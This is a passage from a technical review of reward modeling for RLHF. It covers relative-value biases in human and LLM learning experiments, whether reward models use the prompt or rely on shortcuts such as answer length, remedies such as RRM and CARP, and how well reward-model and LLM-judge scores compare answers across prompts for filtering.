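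Xing looked for traces of this in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes comparing 32 language models. If each model had a single score, the log odds around any loop of comparisons would add up to zero. About 4.2% of the variation in the votes didn't fit this pattern, while chance alone would produce about 2.5%. The excess was statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small. Xing cautions that pooling votes from different people and prompts can produce such an excess without any limits on attention. The result is therefore evidence that a single score per model isn't a perfect description, but only weak evidence about the cause.

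Seeing four answers side by side may expose an error that nobody would notice in a pair, just as the larger dictionary made the smaller one's shortcomings visible. But a labeler with nine answers to read has less time for each. Finding out which effect is larger would require two experiments that vary the number of answers, one with labelers' time per answer fixed and the other with their total time fixed.

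### Learning in fixed company

Psychologists have run controlled tests of a question close to this report's main one. People first learn the values of options that always appear with the same alternatives, then see those options in new combinations.

In *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017) had people choose repeatedly between two abstract symbols, each of which paid a small reward with a fixed probability. People saw what both symbols would have paid. In the first two experiments, with 30 and 24 people, one symbol paid 80% of the time and always appeared with a symbol that paid 20% of the time. Another symbol also paid 80% of the time, but it appeared with one that paid 60% of the time. When the two 80% symbols were first shown together, people preferred the one that had been paired with the 20% symbol.

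A third experiment, with 21 people, set past company directly against actual value:

| Symbol | Pays out | Companion during learning | Companion pays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | B | 10% |
| C | 80% | D | 70% |

People learned to choose symbol A over B and symbol C over D. When A and C first appeared together, people tended to choose A, although C paid more often. They behaved as if they had learned how much better each symbol was than its companion, rather than how good it was on its own.

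The first two experiments also support the explanation that people learn an option's value relative to what stands beside it. They included a symbol that paid 70% of the time, shown beside one that paid 50%, and another that paid 50%, shown beside one that paid 30%. The better symbol in each pair led by 20 percentage points. When these two better symbols were paired with each other, people chose between them at chance. A model that learned only relative values gave an average probability of 62% or 63% to people's first choices in new pairings, while one that learned absolute values gave 42% or 43%, which is worse than guessing.

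Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, had 60 people choose between symbols in four fixed pairs. Two pairs offered a chance to win money, €1 in one and 10 cents in the other, and the remaining two carried a risk of losing the same amounts. The better symbol in each pair gave the good result 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. Afterward, people chose between symbols in every possible pairing, without feedback.

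The better symbol from the 10-cent pair paid an average of 7.5 cents per choice, and the worse symbol from the €1 pair paid 25 cents. Yet people chose the 10-cent symbol in 71% of the comparisons it appeared in and the €1 symbol in only 41%, and they also preferred the 10-cent symbol when choosing directly between the two. They even chose the better symbol from the small-loss pair, which lost money on average, more often than the worse symbol from the small-gain pair, which made money.

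A difference between 7.5 cents and 2.5 cents is hard to notice if the brain uses one scale for everything up to €1. Rescaling each pair makes the difference easier to notice, and people did learn the 10-cent pairs nearly as well as the €1 pairs. But the rescaled values can mislead people when options appear in new pairs. The model that best fitted the choices mixed relative and absolute values, so people had kept some of the absolute information.

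Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri (2021), in *Two sides of the same coin*, followed this up with 800 people across eight versions of a similar task. If rescaling helps people tell the options in a pair apart, making the pairs easier to learn should lead to more rescaling, and so to more mistakes in new pairings. Reducing uncertainty about the outcomes did strengthen the rescaling, which caused systematic errors when options appeared outside their original pairs. LNC2, the Paris laboratory behind the study, describes the process as a shortcut that codes each outcome as a win or a loss. Its benefits within a task can make up for the occasional mistakes it causes when people have to generalize.

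This finding is uncomfortable for anyone training a reward model, because better performance on the original comparisons can go along with worse performance on new ones. But people may not store relative values at all. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel, 2025) offers a simpler explanation, that people prefer whatever they have chosen often. People choose a symbol nearly every time when it is far better than the one it's paired with, and the habit carries over to new pairs.

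They ran nine new tasks with 351 people and reanalyzed six older datasets, including ones from Klein's and Bavard's teams. In most versions of one task, two symbols each paid about 70% of the time, but one had a companion that paid 50% of the time and the other had a companion that paid only 20%. When people practiced both pairs equally, 73% first chose the symbol with the worse companion. In another task, the worse companion paid 40% of the time, and its pair came up only 30 times during learning, against 50 for the other pair. Only 29% then first chose the symbol with the worse companion. Repetition can explain that reversal, but relative value can't easily do so. A model combining reward with repetition also fitted the data better than every alternative they tried. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* proposes a different explanation for the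 same kind of data: people treat reaching the best available outcome as a reward in itself.

The explanations differ on what people carry over from the original pairs, but in all of them it is something other than the option's actual value.

Language models make similar mistakes. In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), Hayes, Yax and Palminteri had GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 choose repeatedly between pairs of options, with a full record of past payoffs in the prompt. Both models tended to favor options that had paid more than the ones they were previously paired with, even over options with higher payoffs. Wording that drew attention to the comparisons strengthened the bias. The bias disappeared when the models were asked to estimate each option's expected payoff before choosing.

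Their follow-up, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024), found the same trade-off in language models as in people. When the prompt explicitly compared the payoffs in each pair, the models chose better within the original pairs and worse in new ones. The models were old and learned from text in the prompt, without any change to their weights, so the experiments don't show what training on rankings does to a reward model.

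Ranking answers differs from these tasks because labelers report opinions they already have, while the participants had to learn from payoffs. The participants are more like the reward model, which also has to learn values from options in fixed groups. But the reward model gets less information. It is trained only on which answer won, whereas the participants saw the actual payoffs and still made mistakes.

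Suppose a reward model were trained on the trials in Klein's third experiment where just one symbol in a pair paid out, and learned only which one did. It would score A 2.6 points above B and C about 0.5 above D. If the scores in each pair happened to average zero, A would get 1.3 and C less than 0.3. The model would then rank A above C, as the participants mistakenly did, and nothing in its data could correct this.

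In another respect, the reward model has an advantage over a person choosing between abstract symbols, because it can use an answer's content to judge its value. A symbol reveals nothing about its value, so a person who has never seen A beside C can rely only on their history with the symbols. If a reward model has learned from thousands of prompts that people want warnings about serious risks, it can recognize that an answer lacks one, even if it has never seen the answers beside it before.

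## Does a reward model judge how well an answer fits the question, or only the answer?

A reward model that judges answers by their content may hardly need the prompt. All the answers in one ranking share a prompt, so any difference between the winner and the loser must be in the answers. The model can therefore lower its training loss using features of the answers alone. It has to use the prompt only when the same feature wins under one prompt and loses under another.

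Length is a simple example. People tend to prefer a long answer to "Explain how vaccines work" and a short one to "In one word, what is the capital of France?" Suppose every training pair contains one long and one short answer, and labelers always pick the one that suits the prompt. The table shows the best a reward model can do if it uses only length:

| Share of prompts where the long answer wins | Score gap in favor of the long answer | Accuracy | Loss |
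|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | as wide as possible | 100% | 0 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 95% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |

A reward model that also used the prompt could bring the loss close to zero in every row. When 95% of prompts favor long answers, using the prompt can lower the loss by only 0.20, compared with 0.69 when the prompts are evenly divided.

Longer rankings don't by themselves solve the problem of a reward model ignoring the question, since length might predict the winner of every pair in a ranking of answers about vaccines. A single pair of answers to a question that calls for a one-word answer would be better evidence that the question matters.

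### Swapping the prompt

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested whether a trained reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, uses the prompt when it compares answers. They measured the score gap between paired answers from two of the model's training datasets, then replaced each prompt with random prompts from the same dataset and rescored the same answers. The gaps stayed centered on their original values. Prompt offsets can't explain this result, because both answers in a pair always had the same prompt and any offset would cancel out of the gap.

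The result is as if answer A, with its warnings about ibuprofen, still beat answer B by the usual margin even when the user had asked how to restart a router. This shows that the answers largely determined the margin. This isn't clearly a mistake, because neither answer helps with a router and there may be no correct preference between them.

To measure the effect, Mao and colleagues split an answer's score into two parts that add up to the whole. The prompt-free reward depends only on the answer, and the prompt-related reward depends on the prompt as well. For a pair of answers, the prompt-free gap is the number d that satisfies

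average over prompts of σ( score gap under that prompt − d ) = 1/2

Subtracting d leaves a gap that favors neither answer on average. The left side falls as d rises, so a simple search finds the right value of d without training another model.

Suppose the long answer leads by 4 points under "explain" and trails by 2 under "in one word", and the two prompts count equally. Then d, the average lead, is 1, and the prompt-related gaps are +3 and −3. If the long answer led by 4 under both prompts, d would be 4 and both gaps would be 0.

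A plain average of scores could be misleading. In an example from the same work, one answer scores a million on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while a second answer scores 0 on those prompts and 1 on the rest. The first answer's average is about 999 points higher, although the second scores higher on 99.9% of prompts. Using probabilities gives a d of about −1, which favors the second answer.

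The result also depends on how much weight each prompt gets. In principle, a prompt's weight is the probability that both answers came from it. When Mao and colleagues can't calculate that, they give the real prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among other prompts. Suppose the gap is 4 under the real prompt and 0 under every other. The prompt-free gap is then 4 if the real prompt has a weight of 1, but only about 0.2 if it has a weight of 0.1. The size of the prompt-free part therefore depends on the weights as well as the reward model. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their split may be inaccurate, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a score.

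### Removing the question

Another way to test a reward model is to delete the question, as *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) did with reward models for mathematics. These models learned from solutions marked correct or incorrect, so the results are not direct evidence about rankings.

The researchers deleted the question, the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer, and measured how much the score changed. Deleting the question generally changed scores least, and keeping only the final answer changed them most. The researchers conclude that the reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent.

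Scores changed more when the team substituted a different question than when it deleted the question, and they changed most when it replaced the numbers in the original question with random ones. A reward model that ignored the question would have given the same scores every time.

The same pattern appears when a reward model chooses among solutions. In one experiment, a small language model wrote eight solutions to each problem in four collections, and a reward model picked one:

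| What the reward model received | Problems solved, average |
|---|---|
| No selection by a reward model | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 35.2% |
| Solution without the question | 32.2% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 32.6% |
| Solution with the wrong question | 24.0% |

The reward model still provided most of its benefit without the question, but none when given the wrong question. One likely reason it still worked without the question is that a written solution repeats much of the problem, including its numbers, so a reader could often guess what was asked. A small effect from deleting the question therefore doesn't show that a reward model ignores the question when it has one. In this experiment, deleting the question did as much damage as deleting half the solution, so the team's heading "Questions Matters Little"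 is too strong.

Swapping prompts had little effect in the first study and a large one here. The subject matter may explain the difference. A solution that uses the wrong numbers is easy to recognize, but two conversational replies to the wrong question can still differ in tone and detail. This is only a guess, because the reward models and their training labels also differed between the studies.

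### Training on the exceptions

Mao and colleagues use their split to decide which pairs to train on. At each step, they calculate how much higher the winning answer's prompt-free reward is than the losing answer's. If the lead is large, the reward model can already pick the winner without the prompt, and further training on that pair could strengthen a shortcut. They return such pairs to the pool for possible use later. They train on pairs where the lead is small or negative, such as one with a short winner that a reward model biased toward length would have scored too low. The cutoff between large and small leads changes during training.

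They tried this on two datasets built to encourage shortcuts, both taken from SHP, a public collection of human preferences. The reward model was a language model with 1 billion parameters. They tested the results on RewardBench, a benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning prompts where a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

In the length-biased dataset, the longer answer won in 80% of pairs. The reward model averaged 50.6% on RewardBench after standard training and 55.8% after training with the new method. During standard training, the prompt-free gaps grew quickly for pairs with a longer winner and shrank for pairs with a shorter one. The new method helped less on the harder chat questions, where accuracy rose only from 29.8% to 31.1%, still far worse than guessing.

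For the second dataset, the team copied pairs of answers and reversed the winner. They added a sentence to each copy's prompt requesting a response as short as possible if the longer answer had originally won, or as long as possible if the shorter one had. The same two answers then appeared under two prompts with opposite winners, which should force a reward model to use the prompt.

Standard training on the mixed data gave 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for training on the original pairs alone. Mao and colleagues explain that length made the reversed copies easy to learn, and the prompt-free reward came to favor the answers people had originally rejected. Their own method reached 51.6% on the mixed data, largely by prioritizing the original pairs. This protected the reward model from the reversed copies, but including them was no better than leaving them out. Reversals may be necessary for learning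 when a feature matters, but crude ones like these aren't enough.

### Adding answers from other prompts

A different remedy is to add mismatched answers to the training data. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RRM* that if 80% of winning answers are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting words. They prove that ordinary training can't always distinguish a preference for answers that meet the prompt's needs from a preference for some feature of the answers, because if the two always occur together, both explanations fit the data equally well.

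Their method, also called RRM, takes each prompt with its winning and losing answers and borrows the four answers from two other prompts. This gives 14 new comparisons, which a simple rule labels without any human help:

- An answer written for this prompt beats any answer borrowed from another.
- Two borrowed answers tie.

Long or heavily formatted answers that won under their own prompts now lose under other prompts, so length and formatting no longer reliably predict which answer wins. These comparisons still don't reveal the prompt offsets.

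The rule can produce odd labels. Under the headache question, answer D, which recommends a dangerous extra dose, would beat an excellent answer about routers. Liu and colleagues assume that even the losing answer is usually acceptable, which is often true but not of answer D. The comparisons also mainly teach relevance to the topic. They don't help a reward model learn that "Paris" suits a request for a one-word answer about France's capital better than three paragraphs about Paris, because both are relevant.

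RRM raised the average accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%. It also used 2.4 million training examples instead of 700,000, so part of the gain could have come from more training. To test for shortcuts more directly, the team added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the winning answers, trained both kinds of reward model, and had them choose among new answers, some of which began with the phrase. The RRM model chose answers that began with it less often than the ordinary reward model did.

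The ties seem to have contributed little. Language models trained with RRM's labels won 52.49% of comparisons against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 after adjusting for length. They won 51.73% without the ties and 33.46% with an ordinary reward model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that RRM's approach is effective.

Mao and colleagues compared their method with RRM on 300,000 preference pairs. For a reward model built on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the RewardBench averages were 0.72 with standard training, 0.77 with RRM and 0.82 with their own method. They suggest that RRM does worse than their method because training on mismatched answers disrupts meaningful preferences. They chose their settings by performance, which may slightly overstate their result, though the settings they tried differed little. RewardBench, like the training data, compares answers to the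 same prompt, so a model could also become more accurate there by getting better at judging answers without considering the prompt.

### Recovering the question from the answer

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CARP, a two-stage method that rewards answers from which a program can recover what the user wanted.

First, they train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of a prompt from a numerical summary of an answer. Each of 20,000 prompts has four answers, three of them written by different language models. The four answers share a prompt but vary in habits such as wordiness and flattery, so the decoder should learn to ignore those habits.

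Next, they train the reward model on ordinary pairs with the decoder's error included in the loss:

−log σ( r_w − r_l + k(s_w − s_l) )

This is the usual pairwise loss with one added term, in which s is the decoder's error and k sets the strength of the effect. If the prompt is easier to recover from the winner, the added term is negative, and the reward model has to widen its score gap to compensate. In theory, the finished score equals the ordinary score minus k times the error.

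The decoder preferred an original answer to a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. But when it had to choose between an answer people had preferred and one they had rejected, it chose the preferred one only 48.7% of the time. Recovering the question therefore gives almost no information about which of two relevant answers is better, and the reward model still has to learn that from people.

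With one answer per prompt, the decoder's accuracy on rewrites was 79.3% for 20,000 prompts and 83.3% for 80,000. So four answers to each prompt worked better than four times as many prompts, but only by 13 of 300 test cases. This is some evidence for collecting several answers, though nobody ranked them.

CARP raised a 9-billion-parameter reward model's overall RewardBench accuracy from 83.22% to 86.83%, compared with 85.93% for RRM. Another test used two long versions of an answer, one of which drifted off topic. The ordinary reward model scored the on-topic version higher 50% of the time, and CARP did so 64.2% of the time.

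Refusals are a problem for this approach. The headache question is easier to infer from answer D's dangerous advice than from answer C's refusal to discuss medicines, so CARP could favor D. Lu and colleagues turn off the added term in extreme cases, but accuracy on safety prompts still fell slightly, from 89.73% to 88.24%. They also warn that the method may reward answers that are relevant but false.

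Three teams have now tested RRM against standard training on RewardBench, with different data and models:

| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning | Average of four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 9B | 78.5% → 83.9% | 94.6% → 90.6% | 80.6% → 84.2% |
| Mao and colleagues, 8B | 67% → 75% | 78% → 82% | 72% → 77% |
| Lu and colleagues, 9B | 89.7% → 81.0% | 82.9% → 91.4% | 83.1% → 84.4% |
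| Lu and colleagues, 2B | 83.2% → 68.9% | 66.2% → 79.5% | 75.5% → 75.5% |

The average usually rises, but safety and reasoning scores sometimes rise and sometimes fall. Lu and colleagues had to adapt RRM's ties to a different kind of reward model, which may explain some of this inconsistency. Still, because the gains appear in different areas each time, it would be risky to credit them to better use of the prompt.

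*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the reward model's representation of a prompt and answer into two parts. The model calculates the score from only one part, and the other is trained to contain as little information about the score as possible.

### When a general standard is right

Some qualities, such as clarity and consistency, are good in an answer to almost any prompt, so a reward model that favors them everywhere has learned something true about what people want. It would also have a large prompt-free part. Mao and colleagues treat the ideal prompt-free gap as zero, which goes too far if one answer is clearer than the other.

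Human choices do contain general preferences of this kind. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that a user with average tastes, given an average prompt, would choose an answer one standard deviation longer 60% of the time. But a common preference isn't always a good guide to quality. By the same estimates, that user would choose a fully accurate answer over an otherwise similar one rated 7 out of 10 for accuracy only 57% of the time.

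A reversal test can separate a sound general standard from a shortcut. It keeps the two answers but changes the prompt so that the answer with the feature in question should become the worse one. A reward model with a sound standard for length should prefer the long answer when the user wants an explanation and the short one when the user wants a single word, while a model relying on a shortcut will keep picking the same answer. A sound model should even prefer an inconsistent answer if the user asks for a comic monologue by someone who keeps contradicting themselves. Using a random prompt or no prompt can't separate a standard from a shortcut, because a preference based on either one would persist.

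*RMGAP* (2026) is a benchmark built on this idea. Each item has four answers in different styles and four prompts, each written so that a different answer is best. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that ignored the prompt would pick the same answer all four times and be right once. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model from 2025, averages about 70% on the benchmark, so it does use the prompt, though not reliably.

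These prompts state the preferred style explicitly, so a reward model might learn to respond to little more than that wording. The pregnancy example is a harder test because the user never asks for warnings, and the reward model has to infer that they matter.

Some changes to the prompt shouldn't affect an answer's score. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested the same Skywork model on identical answers while changing only the race or gender mentioned in the prompt. The model scored answers higher with the version of the prompt they were written for, which would encourage a language model to tailor its answers to race or gender. So a larger prompt-related part isn't always an improvement either. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use several kinds of substitute prompt, including rewordings, which should barely affect the scores.

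None of these studies varied K when training a reward model. Long rankings could make a reward model rely more on shortcuts by reducing the number of prompts it is trained on. If 5% of prompts call for a short answer, a plan with nine judgments on each of 400 prompts includes about 20 such prompts, while a plan with two judgments on each of 1,800 prompts includes about 90. But nine answers are more likely than two to include a good short answer and a bad long one, which would make length a less reliable cue even within a single prompt. A reversal test on reward models trained under each plan would show which effect is larger.

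## Can scores learned within questions be compared between questions?

A reward model could pass a reversal test and still score an answer about headaches above a better answer about routers. Ranking answers to the same prompt doesn't determine that prompt's offset, the constant added to all its scores, but a developer who filters answers to different prompts by score relies on those offsets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how well such filtering works.

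### The best 30% of a mixed pool

Their protocol, Poolwise, starts with a pool of answers to many prompts. A reward model scores every answer, and the developer keeps the top-scoring 30%, whichever prompts they belong to. Poolwise measures success by the average human rating of the kept answers. Poolwise also reports within-prompt accuracy, which is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the better-rated of two answers to the same prompt.

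The main pool had 378 prompts from HelpSteer with four answers each. A single annotator had rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping 30% meant selecting 454 of the 1,512 answers. Random selection gives an average rating of 2.83, and selecting by the ratings themselves gives 3.73. Six publicly released reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each reached 3.20 to 3.33, about half of the possible improvement over random selection.

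Nearly all of the shortfall came from comparing prompts badly. If a developer kept each reward model's order within every prompt but used the ratings to decide how many answers to take from each prompt, the average rating would rise by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Ranking the answers within each prompt perfectly as well would add only another 0.035 to 0.055. The first gain is somewhat overstated, because the same noisy ratings were used to choose the answers and to judge the choice. But for this kind of filtering, better comparisons between prompts seem to offer much more than better rankings within them.

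### Training with and without the average

The researchers then trained their own reward models to see whether information about prompt averages would help. They used ratings instead of rankings, because the error in matching ratings splits into two parts. For the answers to one prompt, let r_j be the score of answer j, h_j its rating and e_j = r_j − h_j the error. With a bar for the average over the prompt's answers,

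average of e_j² = average of (e_j − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)²

The first term measures the error in the gaps between the answers' scores, and the second measures the error in their average. If the ratings are 4, 3, 3 and 2 and the scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0, every gap is correct, so the first term is 0. The average score is 2 points too low, so the second term is 4.

The three training conditions differed only in the second term:

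- With correct averages, the reward model learned from the whole formula.
- With permuted averages, the second term used the average rating of some other prompt.
- With omitted averages, the researchers dropped the second term, which leaves the offset free, as rankings do.

They fine-tuned Qwen3 language models of two sizes on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated answers each. They trained each version five times from different random seeds, and tested it on 1,123 other HelpSteer prompts:

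| Condition | Rating of selected answers, 1.7B | Within-prompt accuracy, 1.7B | Rating of selected answers, 0.6B | Within-prompt accuracy, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct averages | 3.345 | 0.753 | 3.297 | 0.734 |
| Permuted averages | 3.234 | 0.747 | 3.175 | 0.737 |
| Omitted averages | 3.226 | 0.761 | 3.202 | 0.742 |

At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained without averages had the best within-prompt accuracy, but the answers it selected were rated 0.118 points lower than those selected by the model trained with correct averages. That is about an eighth of the distance between random and perfect selection on these prompts. The smaller models showed the same pattern, and training with correct averages led to higher-rated selections with every seed. A developer who chose between these models by within-prompt accuracy would therefore choose the wrong one for filtering. The differences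 in accuracy are small, so they aren't good evidence that learning averages makes within-prompt rankings worse.

The omitted-average models learned from the sizes of rating gaps, so they aren't quite the same as models trained on rankings. A separate experiment included the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, with 6,667 pairs of answers from a later dataset, HelpSteer2. On the original pool of 378 prompts, the 1.7-billion-parameter model with correct averages selected answers rated 3.222 on average, compared with 3.042 for the Bradley-Terry model. When the task was to pick the best of four answers to each prompt, the correct-average model's advantage shrank from 0.180 points to 0.016, a difference that could easily be chance. Correct averages also gave the best within-prompt accuracy in this experiment, so better ranking within prompts may explain a little of the advantage in the pool, but probably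 not much.

### Subtracting the average from finished models

A second test suggests that the offsets of models trained on pairs have some value, though the experiments above might suggest otherwise. For each prompt, the researchers had two small language models write six reference answers each, and averaged the scores that a released reward model gave to all twelve. They then subtracted this average from the score of every answer to that prompt in the pool. This preserves the order of answers within each prompt but changes which answers make the top 30%.

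If the offsets had been mostly noise, removing them should have helped. Instead, the average rating of the selected answers fell for all six reward models:

| Reward model | Training data | Change in rating after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | −0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs | −0.264 |
| Tulu-3-8B | Pairs | −0.148 |
| URM-8B | Ratings | −0.150 |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | −0.128 |
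| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | −0.066 |

For the first model, the subtraction replaced half of the selected answers. The new answers had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for the ones they replaced, which accounts for the loss of 0.33. The losses persisted whether the researchers kept 10% or 70% of the pool.

So reward models trained only on pairs carry useful information across prompts, even though their training loss doesn't require it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also found drops in quality with two other kinds of label. On 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, the share of selected answers that followed them fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. On summaries of 500 news articles, five of the six models selected summaries that covered less of the important content, though one of those drops was small enough to be chance.

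Subtracting the average score of a question's reference answers can do harm. Suppose the reference answers average 3 on an easy factual question and 0 on a hard tax question. A correct factual answer that scored 3 drops to 0, while a mediocre tax answer that scored 1 stays at 1 and now ranks higher. The adjusted score measures how much better an answer is than what small language models usually write, so a good answer gets no credit if good answers to that question are common. In the HelpSteer pool, subtraction moved selections away from the prompts with the best answers and toward those with the worst.

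The reference average therefore contains both real differences in quality and the arbitrary part of the offset. The experiment doesn't separate the two, and shows only that the differences in quality outweighed the arbitrary part.

### Reading the question

To find out whether this information depends on the prompt, the researchers replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." Across the HelpSteer prompts, the correlation between a reward model's average score for a prompt's answers and their average human rating was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the original prompts, but between −0.03 and 0.15 with the fixed instruction. The average scores still varied a lot between the original prompts, since answers to the same question resemble each other, but this variation no longer matched people's ratings. The reward models evidently need the question to judge which prompts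 have good answers, even if much of the difference in score between two answers to the same question doesn't depend on it. However, the fixed instruction is an odd input and could have disturbed the scores in other ways.

Even when the models are given the real question, some of the variation in their scores between prompts is wrong. In HelpSteer2, average human ratings hardly differ between prompts, but differences between prompts account for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. Nearly all of the released models tested scored answers lower when the prompt was longer, while human ratings showed no clear difference by prompt length.

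A fixed cutoff can also keep a different share of the answers in new data. A cutoff set to keep 30% of the answers in half of the HelpSteer pool kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. The answers it kept from HelpSteer2 had average ratings of 3.19 to 3.39, much like those it kept from HelpSteer, so the larger share isn't necessarily a failure. But a developer who wanted a fixed share of the data would have to choose a new cutoff.

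Better selection may also make no difference to the language model trained on the selected data. In a preliminary test, the researchers used DPO to train one model on data filtered by raw scores and another on data filtered after subtraction. Each won about 50% of its comparisons with the starting model, so neither filter produced a detectable gain. Better filtering may still help, because the test was weak: when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, their AI judges gave a consistent verdict on only 8% to 27% of prompts.

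### Good agreement overall, poor choices on each prompt

The opposite mistake is to assume that scores that are reliable for comparing prompts are also reliable for choosing between answers to one prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 grade four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, its grades correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data. Within prompts, measured by subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores, the correlation was 0.27.

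Using the judge's grades to choose among the four answers achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over a random pick. The judge chose the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's grades and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. From these figures, the overall correlation splits roughly as follows:

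√(0.74 × 0.81) × 0.53 + √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 ≈ 0.41 + 0.06 = 0.47

For the sum to be correct, the correlation between prompt averages must be 0.53. Only about 0.06 of the 0.47 comes from telling answers to the same prompt apart, and only that part matters when choosing between them.

Landesberg found a higher correlation overall than within prompts for five other judges too. The best, GPT-5.2, had correlations of 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts and captured 69% of the available improvement, so a judge can be good at both. Rescaling the grades to match the reference scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but didn't improve the choices, because it doesn't change the order of the answers.

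Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different grades, so two-thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were ties. Asking it which of two answers was better raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61%. But when choosing among four answers on a fixed computing budget, comparing every pair did worse than grading.

Which mistake is worse depends on the task and on how much quality really varies between prompts. Differences between prompts account for 81% of the variation in these reference scores, 26% in HelpSteer's human ratings and almost none in HelpSteer2's. Reporting accuracy within prompts separately from selection across prompts, as Poolwise does, would reveal either weakness.

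### Comparing a poem with a tax answer

Labelers could supply the missing information directly by comparing answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues argued in 2024 that such comparisons would also be more reliable. They assume that the scores of answers to one prompt follow a normal distribution with variance σ², and that prompts differ in their averages. If those averages have variance τ², the gap between two answers has variance

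- 2σ² when they share a prompt,
- 2σ² + 2τ² when they come from different prompts.

The gap between answers to different prompts is wider on average, and labelers make fewer mistakes when the gap is wide. Suppose σ² and τ² are both 1, and a labeler picks the better answer with a probability given by the logistic function of the gap, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The labeler would then be right about 73% of the time for answers to the same prompt and about 78% for answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues prove that comparisons across prompts keep this advantage for other symmetric, single-peaked distributions.

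But a reward model learns little from comparing answers of very different quality, and the same work notes elsewhere that reward models estimate gaps best from answers fairly close in quality. Some of the wider gap also reflects differences between prompts, which don't help pick the best answer to one prompt.

Nevertheless, in experiments, reward models trained on comparisons between answers to different prompts generally picked better answers to a given prompt. The experiments used six small language models, now very old, and dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. The team trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons, either between two answers to the same prompt or between answers to prompts chosen at random. Each reward model then picked the best of 500 answers to each test prompt.

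To find out why, the team scored ten answers to each prompt and built two artificial datasets. The first paired the two middle answers, which were close in quality. On these pairs, ordinary comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model, and comparisons between prompts worked much better. The second paired the best answer with the worst, and the advantage of comparing between prompts mostly disappeared. Randomly sampled pairs had an average quality gap close to that of the middle pairs, so the benefit might be common in practice.

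The weakness of all these experiments is that the labeler was a reward model with random errors added, not a person. The model scored every answer on a single scale, so comparing a poem with a tax answer was no harder for it than comparing two poems with the same gap in score. People may have no such common scale. One labeler might prefer the tax answer because taxes matter more, while another might prefer the poem because it is closer to the best possible poem. If labelers disagree about what the comparison means, the resulting errors could outweigh the benefit of comparing answers with wider gaps in score.

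Shen and colleagues argue that people should be able to compare answers across two prompts that differ by one word but mean the same thing, because the difference should hardly affect which answers are helpful. They concede that scores might change too abruptly between prompts for this to work when the prompts are less alike.

Their example suggests a cautious design in which labelers compare answers only across similar prompts, such as two questions about painkillers. A chain of these comparisons could connect distant topics, though the errors would add up. If each comparison has an independent error of the same size, the standard error over a chain of 25 is five times that of one. A developer could first check whether labelers agree on these comparisons about as often as they agree when comparing answers to the same prompt.

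### Ratings, thresholds and satisfied users

Rating each answer separately avoids strange comparisons, and the Poolwise experiments show that average ratings can improve selection. But *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) notes that raters can interpret the same scale differently and may miss subtle differences when they see one answer at a time.

How people give ratings also affects what the numbers mean. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored answers from 1 to 7, either one at a time or in pairs. The two methods implied different preferences in 58% of 500 comparisons, though not every disagreement was a reversal, because answers could tie. The researchers' explanation, much like Hsee's, is that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers together.

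HelpSteer's ratings vary between prompts, unlike HelpSteer2's, perhaps partly because annotators rated HelpSteer's answers independently and HelpSteer2's one after another. People who rate several answers in a row may use the scale to spread those answers out, which would remove most of the information about how good they are as a group. The two datasets also differ in their raters and in where the answers came from, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski can't tell which difference is responsible.

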